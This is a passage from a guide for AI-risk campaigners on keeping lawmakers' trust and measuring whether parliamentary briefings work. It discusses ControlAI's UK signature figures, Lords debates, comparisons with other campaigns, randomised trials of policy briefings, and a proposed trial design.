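Trust can fall much faster than it builds. The lawmaker in the earlier example was 94% sure, or 16 to 1, that an advocate was candid. Suppose a candid advocate makes a seriously false claim in 2% of briefings and a persuader does so in 20%. If a staffer catches the advocate in one such claim, the odds fall to 1.6 to 1, or about 62%, which more than cancels the gain from the second concession.

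False claims are only one way to lose an office's trust. Advocates also lose it when they:

- repeat or publish something a lawmaker said in private. García Martínez once took notes so frantically that a parliamentarian became uneasy
- announce a lawmaker's support before the lawmaker has agreed to the wording
- exaggerate what a bill would do, so that the lawmaker has to retract a statement
- tell one party something they wouldn't tell the other
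- stop answering emails once they have a signature
- let the office learn from a journalist who funds them.

A mistake is easier to repair if the advocate reports it first. The advocate should email the office to explain what was wrong, give the correct fact and say whether the error affects the request. If the lawmaker has already used the claim in public, the advocate should phone immediately and offer to take the blame on the record.

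### What to disclose

The office needs to know anything that would make a reasonable listener discount the advice. That includes the visitors' employer, its largest funders and any AI investments those funders hold. It also includes the visitors' own shares, recent jobs and job applications in the industry, and the organisation's ultimate aim if it goes beyond today's request. Two campaigners could cover all this in about half a minute:

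> "We work for a group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which goes well beyond what we're asking for today. Most of our money comes from two donors, and one of them has shares in an AI company. Their names are on this sheet. I used to work for that company, but I've sold my shares. We wrote the draft question ourselves, so please have someone check it. We don't need an answer now."

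An unpaid constituent could disclose much less. An academic should mention research grants and consulting fees from AI companies, and a company's lobbyist should say which proposals would cost the company money and which would hurt its rivals. If a funder insists on anonymity, the visitor should say so and let the office decide how much it matters.

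## Judging whether a briefing worked

Parliamentarians are polite whatever they think, so campaigners may leave a briefing feeling that it went well even if it didn't. García Martínez looks instead for actions, such as supporting the campaign, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event in Parliament.

A lawmaker's actions after a briefing are better evidence that it worked than her thanks, but she can have several reasons for any of them. An MP may introduce the visitors to a colleague because they impressed her, or because she wants the colleague to deal with them instead.

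### What to look for

| Result | How to observe it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Thanks, nods, a meeting that runs over time | Being polite is part of the job |
| Understanding | The lawmaker explains the argument, and the best objection to it, without notes | They may have known it already, or may be repeating phrases |
| Belief | Someone unconnected with the campaign asks how serious they think the risk is | People tend to tell campaigners what they hope to hear |
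| Public position | A signature, an article or a speech | Signing takes minutes, and somebody else may have written the speech |
| Official act | A written question, an amendment or a debate | The lawmaker may have planned it anyway, or may be doing a colleague a favour |
| Changed law | The text of an Act | Many people push for any law, and it may not work as they hoped |

A lawmaker can reach one result in the table without reaching those above it. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one peer agreed that there was "real danger ahead" and called a moratorium on superintelligence highly desirable, but did not think it possible in the short term while Donald Trump was president (Parallel Parliament). A campaign that counted only support for a moratorium would have recorded this peer as a failure. Another lawmaker might ask a minister a written question out of curiosity, without believing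 any of the argument.

A lawmaker quoting the briefing is also weaker evidence of success than it seems. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) found that people in Congress most often use scientific information to support positions they already hold. A senator who repeats an advocate's figure at a hearing may already have been looking for one to support their position. The advocate has still helped an ally, but shouldn't claim to have changed the senator's mind.

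García Martínez describes a public stance as a "tangible, verifiable signal" that lawmakers understand the issue. Anyone can verify that an MP signed a statement, but a signature doesn't show that the MP understands the issue. ControlAI's statement is three short paragraphs long, and an MP could agree with all of it while thinking that an engineer writes an AI model's behaviour line by line. Browne gave much better evidence of having thought about the issue when he argued for a prohibition on superintelligence in an article under his own name. An unprepared answer to a hostile question would be even better evidence, because nobody could have drafted it for him.

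### ControlAI's record in the UK

ControlAI has published more about its results than most campaigns do. García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, nearly all of them to parliamentarians themselves. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. By May 2025, García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had agreed to support the statement. ControlAI's report on the period to January 2026 put the share at about one in two.

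Two members of Torchbearer Community, lgonza and a co-author, published the latest detailed count. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. Its *conversion rate* (the share of lawmakers briefed who then did what it asked) was about 48.5%.

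Dividing the 125 signatures by the 160 meetings doesn't give a valid success rate, because some lawmakers signed by email without ever having a meeting, and others had signed before their meeting began. The 48.5% figure counts only lawmakers who weren't already supporters when they met. Even if all 160 meetings were with such lawmakers, about 78 of them would have signed afterwards, leaving at least 45 or so signatures that ControlAI's meetings didn't directly produce. The two authors estimate that emails from constituents account for only five to ten of these. Colleagues' recommendations may explain many of the others, as García Martínez believes, but nobody has published a breakdown.

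The rise from a third to nearly a half is just as hard to interpret. If nobody from the first 70 meetings signed later, roughly 60% of the lawmakers in the next 90 must have done so. ControlAI may have become better at explaining the risk. But more of the later meetings came through supporters, who would tend to introduce colleagues likely to agree, and an MP risks less by adding the hundredth name than the third. Some of the lawmakers briefed early may also have taken a year to decide.

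Accounts differ on when ControlAI's campaign began. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and systematic briefing to November, as does ControlAI's website. The comparison by lgonza and a co-author starts in December and gives the campaign's length as 16 months, which makes 125 signatures a rate of nearly eight a month. Counting from September, the campaign took about 20 months, and the rate falls to about six a month.

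### Two debates in the House of Lords

Supporters often cite two Lords debates as evidence that the signatures had an effect. On 8 January 2026 a Conservative peer, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Three weeks later Labour's Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Both were questions for short debate, which end without a vote.

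Lord Hunt opened by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked the group and took the two debates in a month as a sign of growing concern (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The members had no need to thank ControlAI publicly, so their thanks are good evidence that it helped, though not proof that the debates wouldn't have happened without it. In his question, Lord Fairfax quoted the head of MI5 on AI systems that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so the security service had also given peers a reason to ask.

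The government did not change its policy. Hersey (2026) reported in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* that the minister argued Britain could best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and deploying AI. On 3 February Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, asked when the government expected superintelligence and what it would mean for the UK. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human abilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Campaigners can quote this answer to the next minister, but Lord Leong was describing what some experts believe and did not commit the government to anything.

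By July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described Berger as "leading the charge" through ControlAI. The group has therefore helped create active supporters rather than just a list of names. But it has not yet changed a law, and the Commons passed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill without the kill switch amendment.

### Comparing ControlAI with eight other campaigns

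To find out whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, which they chose for their variety. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most resource-efficient they had found, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. They declared their ties to the group, which had also supplied some of the data.

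| Campaign | What it collected | Time | Commitment, as the two authors rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | High |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | High |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on the EU) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Moderate |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 MPs' signatures on a motion | 3.5 years | Moderate to high |
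| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Low |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signatories | About 3 years | Medium |
| Results UK | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | Low |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | High |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters' pledges | About 12 months | Very low |

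Most of these numbers measure different things. Promising a canvasser to think about the climate is very different from backing a bill as an MP. The two authors acknowledge this, but they also had to judge how much each signature committed the signer to, and they gave ControlAI's statement the top rating. An MP might disagree with that rating, since the statement asks for "binding regulation" without specifying any.

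MPs are the easiest group to compare. About 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, so it recruited nearly three a month over 16 months, about the same as Zero Hour. The People's Pledge recruited about seven a month and the Big Ask nearly ten. ControlAI looks faster in the comparison because its total also includes peers and devolved members. The comparison also lists ControlAI as reaching 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which is roughly what you get by dividing its 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster alone. But 32 of the 125 sit in devolved legislatures, and including the roughly 280 devolved seats lowers the figure to about 7%.

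ControlAI may well have been unusually efficient for its size. It had only about three people briefing UK politicians, started with no contacts, and was raising a subject few MPs had heard of. The People's Pledge, by contrast, began with 61% of the public already wanting a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

Public attention to AI was also rising throughout the campaign, so some lawmakers would have started to worry about it even if ControlAI had never contacted them. The lawmakers it met had chosen to come, so they may have been more inclined to agree than those who ignored its emails. Adding more campaigns to the table wouldn't solve either problem, because none of them shows what the same lawmakers would have done without a briefing.

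The comparison also covers only signatures. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the referendum on leaving the EU. Nobody knows yet whether ControlAI's list will matter as much, so it's too early to calculate how cheaply the group reduces the risk of extinction.

### Briefing legislators at random

Adam Zelizer's experiment with state legislators shows what they do without a briefing. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans' Caucus in a southern US state. He told Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that he picked four of his 16 bills at random for each of about 75 legislators, handed over a one-page report and talked for about 15 minutes. The legislators he hadn't briefed on a bill showed how much support it would have had anyway.

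Zelizer found that roughly one extra legislator cosponsored a bill for every 20 conversations about it. That rate is much lower than ControlAI's 48.5%, but the two figures measure different things because Zelizer subtracted the legislators who would have signed anyway, which ControlAI has no way to do.

He returned in 2016 to test whether the effect spread. Most legislators in the state shared a suite with one or two others, so he could check whether people supported a bill more often when only their officemate had heard about it. Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”*, gives these estimates for both years together, from a version of the analysis that doesn't adjust for differences between individual legislators:

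| Who received the briefing | Rise in support (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The legislator only | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| An officemate only | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Both | 12.1 | 2.9 |

The combined effect is larger than the sum of the other two, so an advocate with time for two more meetings might do well to visit a supporter's closest colleagues. But the evidence that support spreads is weaker than the table suggests. In the 2015 data alone, briefing an officemate made no difference. Zelizer has also put the effect on officemates at 60% of the direct effect in one account and 80% in another.

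The reports went out between the fifth and eighth weeks of a 14-week session. According to Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, support began to rise in the eighth or ninth week and kept growing until the thirteenth, while officemates didn't follow until about the tenth or twelfth. A follow-up the day after each meeting would have missed these changes.

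These results probably overstate what an AI campaigner could achieve. Veterans' bills are popular with both parties, and Zelizer (*Legislating while Learning*, 2018) found that information had the most influence on bills that legislators were already inclined to support. He was also working for the legislators' colleagues. An outside advocate who briefed some of the legislators in 2016, apparently the citizen advocate in Camp and colleagues' study, made almost no difference.

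Even a bill for a popular cause can gain cosponsors and go no further. One of the bills would have helped students in military training, whose extra classes used up their state scholarships before they graduated. Hardly anyone objected to the idea, but the bill failed because it cost money.

### Matching researchers with congressional offices

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* reports what Crowley, Scott and colleagues believe was the first randomised trial of this kind in the US Congress. In 2019 they randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Half of the programme's work was finding out what the chosen offices wanted to know about children and families, and the other half was training researchers and introducing those who could help to the offices. Nobody lobbied for a bill. The remaining offices received only research material that was already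 public.

About six months later, staffers in the chosen offices valued research for understanding issues 7% more highly than staffers in the other offices. They didn't value it any more for deciding policy directly or for defending a position. The researchers also read the 405 bills on children and families that the offices had introduced, and found that 108 mentioned research, for example by citing a study or calling for one. Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3% more of the chosen offices had introduced a bill that mentioned research, though it's unclear whether they mean percentage points.

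A bill that mentions research isn't necessarily a good bill, or one that will pass. The same caution applies to *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023), which found that state legislators who were emailed fact sheets wrote 24% more posts about COVID containing research language. Both trials counted words, which is easy to do fairly but gives only weak evidence of whether anyone understood the research.

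The programme in Congress differed from most AI risk briefings because it started with what the office had asked for and didn't end by asking the office for anything. It's a good model for an academic who wants to help an office understand AI, but much less so for a campaigner who arrives with a statement to sign.

### Forty-five minutes with Brazilian mayors

The best evidence that a short briefing can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment run with a national association of local governments at its 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the experiment and invited them to a session on raising tax revenue. An instructor spent 30 minutes explaining, without jargon, that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. The mayors then had 15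 minutes for questions and took home a printed summary.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and they were younger and better educated than those who stayed away. Comparing the two would have shown partly what young graduates do. The researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, then adjusted for attendance:

effect on those who attended ≈ difference between the groups ÷ share who attended

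Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later. Attending raised the chance that a town used reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7%. This corresponds to a difference of only about four points between the invited and uninvited groups. The standard error for the effect of attending was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 21 points.

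The session also had a lasting effect on what people knew. Mayors who had attended gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters worked, and so did their tax officials, most likely because the mayors had passed the information on. In a separate experiment with 764 local officials, Hjort and colleagues found that the officials gave new research substantial weight on average, though about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. The officials showed no sign of favouring results that fitted what they already believed, unlike the Danish politicians who misread figures about public and private schools.

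A mayor can order reminder letters without anyone's approval, the letters cost little, and several trials had already shown that they work. An MP can't prohibit superintelligence alone, and no trial has shown which policy would prevent a catastrophe. The trusted host probably also helped. The result therefore applies best to small requests that a lawmaker can carry out alone, such as putting a written question to a minister. It gives little guidance on whether a 45-minute briefing could win support for a worldwide ban.

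None of these trials involved AI. Schiff and Schiff's email experiment did, but it measured interest in a webinar. Rutgers' *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) describes a plan to send AI policy briefs to state legislators with scientific training and track the bills they sponsor, but it reports no results and mentions no control group.

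### A test for AI risk briefings

A campaign can create a control group without turning anyone away, by letting chance decide who gets a briefing first. Health researchers have used this approach with government bodies. Williamson, in *Supporting Policy In Health with Research*, describes a trial in which six Sydney health agencies received a training programme at different times. For AI briefings, it could work like this:

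1. The campaign lists lawmakers who have agreed to a meeting, leaving out anyone who has already signed or heard the briefing.
2. A university team sorts them by party and chamber, then randomly picks half of each group to meet in the next six months. The others get a date at least nine months away.
3. Every office receives the same one-page summary and the same written request, so that the groups differ only in whether they have had a briefing.
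4. In the ninth month, the team measures what both groups know and what they have done.
5. The campaign briefs the second group.

Without the third step, the trial would not separate the effect of a briefing from the effect of being asked to sign a statement. ControlAI's experience shows that some lawmakers will sign as soon as they receive the statement.

Some lawmakers would agree to a ten-minute interview, though they wouldn't sit an exam. The interviewer could ask why a company can't simply delete a behaviour it doesn't want, what the proposed policy would do, and what the best argument against it is. People who don't know which group each lawmaker was in would mark the answers. They should take off marks for exaggeration, such as saying that all experts expect extinction, or the test would reward alarm. *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers’ use of research evidence*, by Long, Green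 and colleagues, describes a survey, already tried out on 80 congressional staffers, that could supply questions about how an office uses research.

Lawmakers who enjoyed the briefing will probably be more willing to give an interview, which would distort the results. Public records cover every lawmaker, so they avoid this problem. The team can search Hansard for each lawmaker's questions, speeches and amendments, and should write down in advance which of these will count as evidence that the briefing worked.

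The number of lawmakers needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 20% would support the request after receiving it in writing, and a briefing would raise this to 35%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and no more than a 5% chance of mistaking luck for one. The number in each group is then:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.275 × 0.725) + 0.84 × √(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65)]² ÷ (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 138

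Here 0.275 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. García Martínez gave about eight introductory briefings a month, so three people at that pace could brief 138 lawmakers in about six months. Finding 276 lawmakers who have agreed to meet would be harder. If the team instead randomised everyone the campaign planned to invite, and only half accepted, the difference between the groups would shrink from 15 points to 7.5, and each group would need about 500 lawmakers. US state legislatures, with more than 7,300 members, are the most realistic place to find that many.

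A test of signatures alone might need far fewer lawmakers. If briefings really raised support from 5% to 45%, about 20 lawmakers in each group would usually be enough to show it. ControlAI could run a trial of that size within a few months. The larger trial is for measuring outcomes that briefings probably affect less, such as whether lawmakers take any official action afterwards.

If MPs who have had the briefing persuade colleagues who haven't, the trial will underestimate the briefing's effect. The interviewer can ask lawmakers whom they have discussed AI with. Alternatively, the team can assign people who share an office to the same group, though the trial would then need more lawmakers.

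A split result might be the most informative outcome. If briefed lawmakers signed more often but couldn't explain the risk any better, the campaign would be collecting signatures without informing anyone. If they understood the risk better but supported the request no more often, the briefing would have explained the risk well, and the campaign would need to reconsider its request. Nine months is too short to show whether support lasts, so the team should check the first group's records again a year later, even though it would no longer have a control group.

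### Keeping score without a research budget

A volunteer who meets ten offices a year can't run a trial, but can keep honest records in a spreadsheet:

- Before each meeting, write down what the office would have to do for it to count as a success, and by what date.
- Note what the lawmaker had already said, signed or done about AI.
- Record how the lawmaker or staffer explained the risk at the end, in their own words, including any mistakes.
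- List every office contacted, including those that refused or never replied.
- Count signatures that followed a meeting separately from those that didn't.
- Search the public record after three months and again after a year.
- Look up a few similar lawmakers who had no meeting, and count what they did too.
- Ask someone who doubts the campaign to read the results before publishing them.

If more offices accept than the volunteer can see at once, the volunteer can easily randomize the order by drawing names from a hat. Ten offices would be enough to detect only a huge effect, but 30 volunteers who used the same request and kept the same records could pool their results as a randomized trial.
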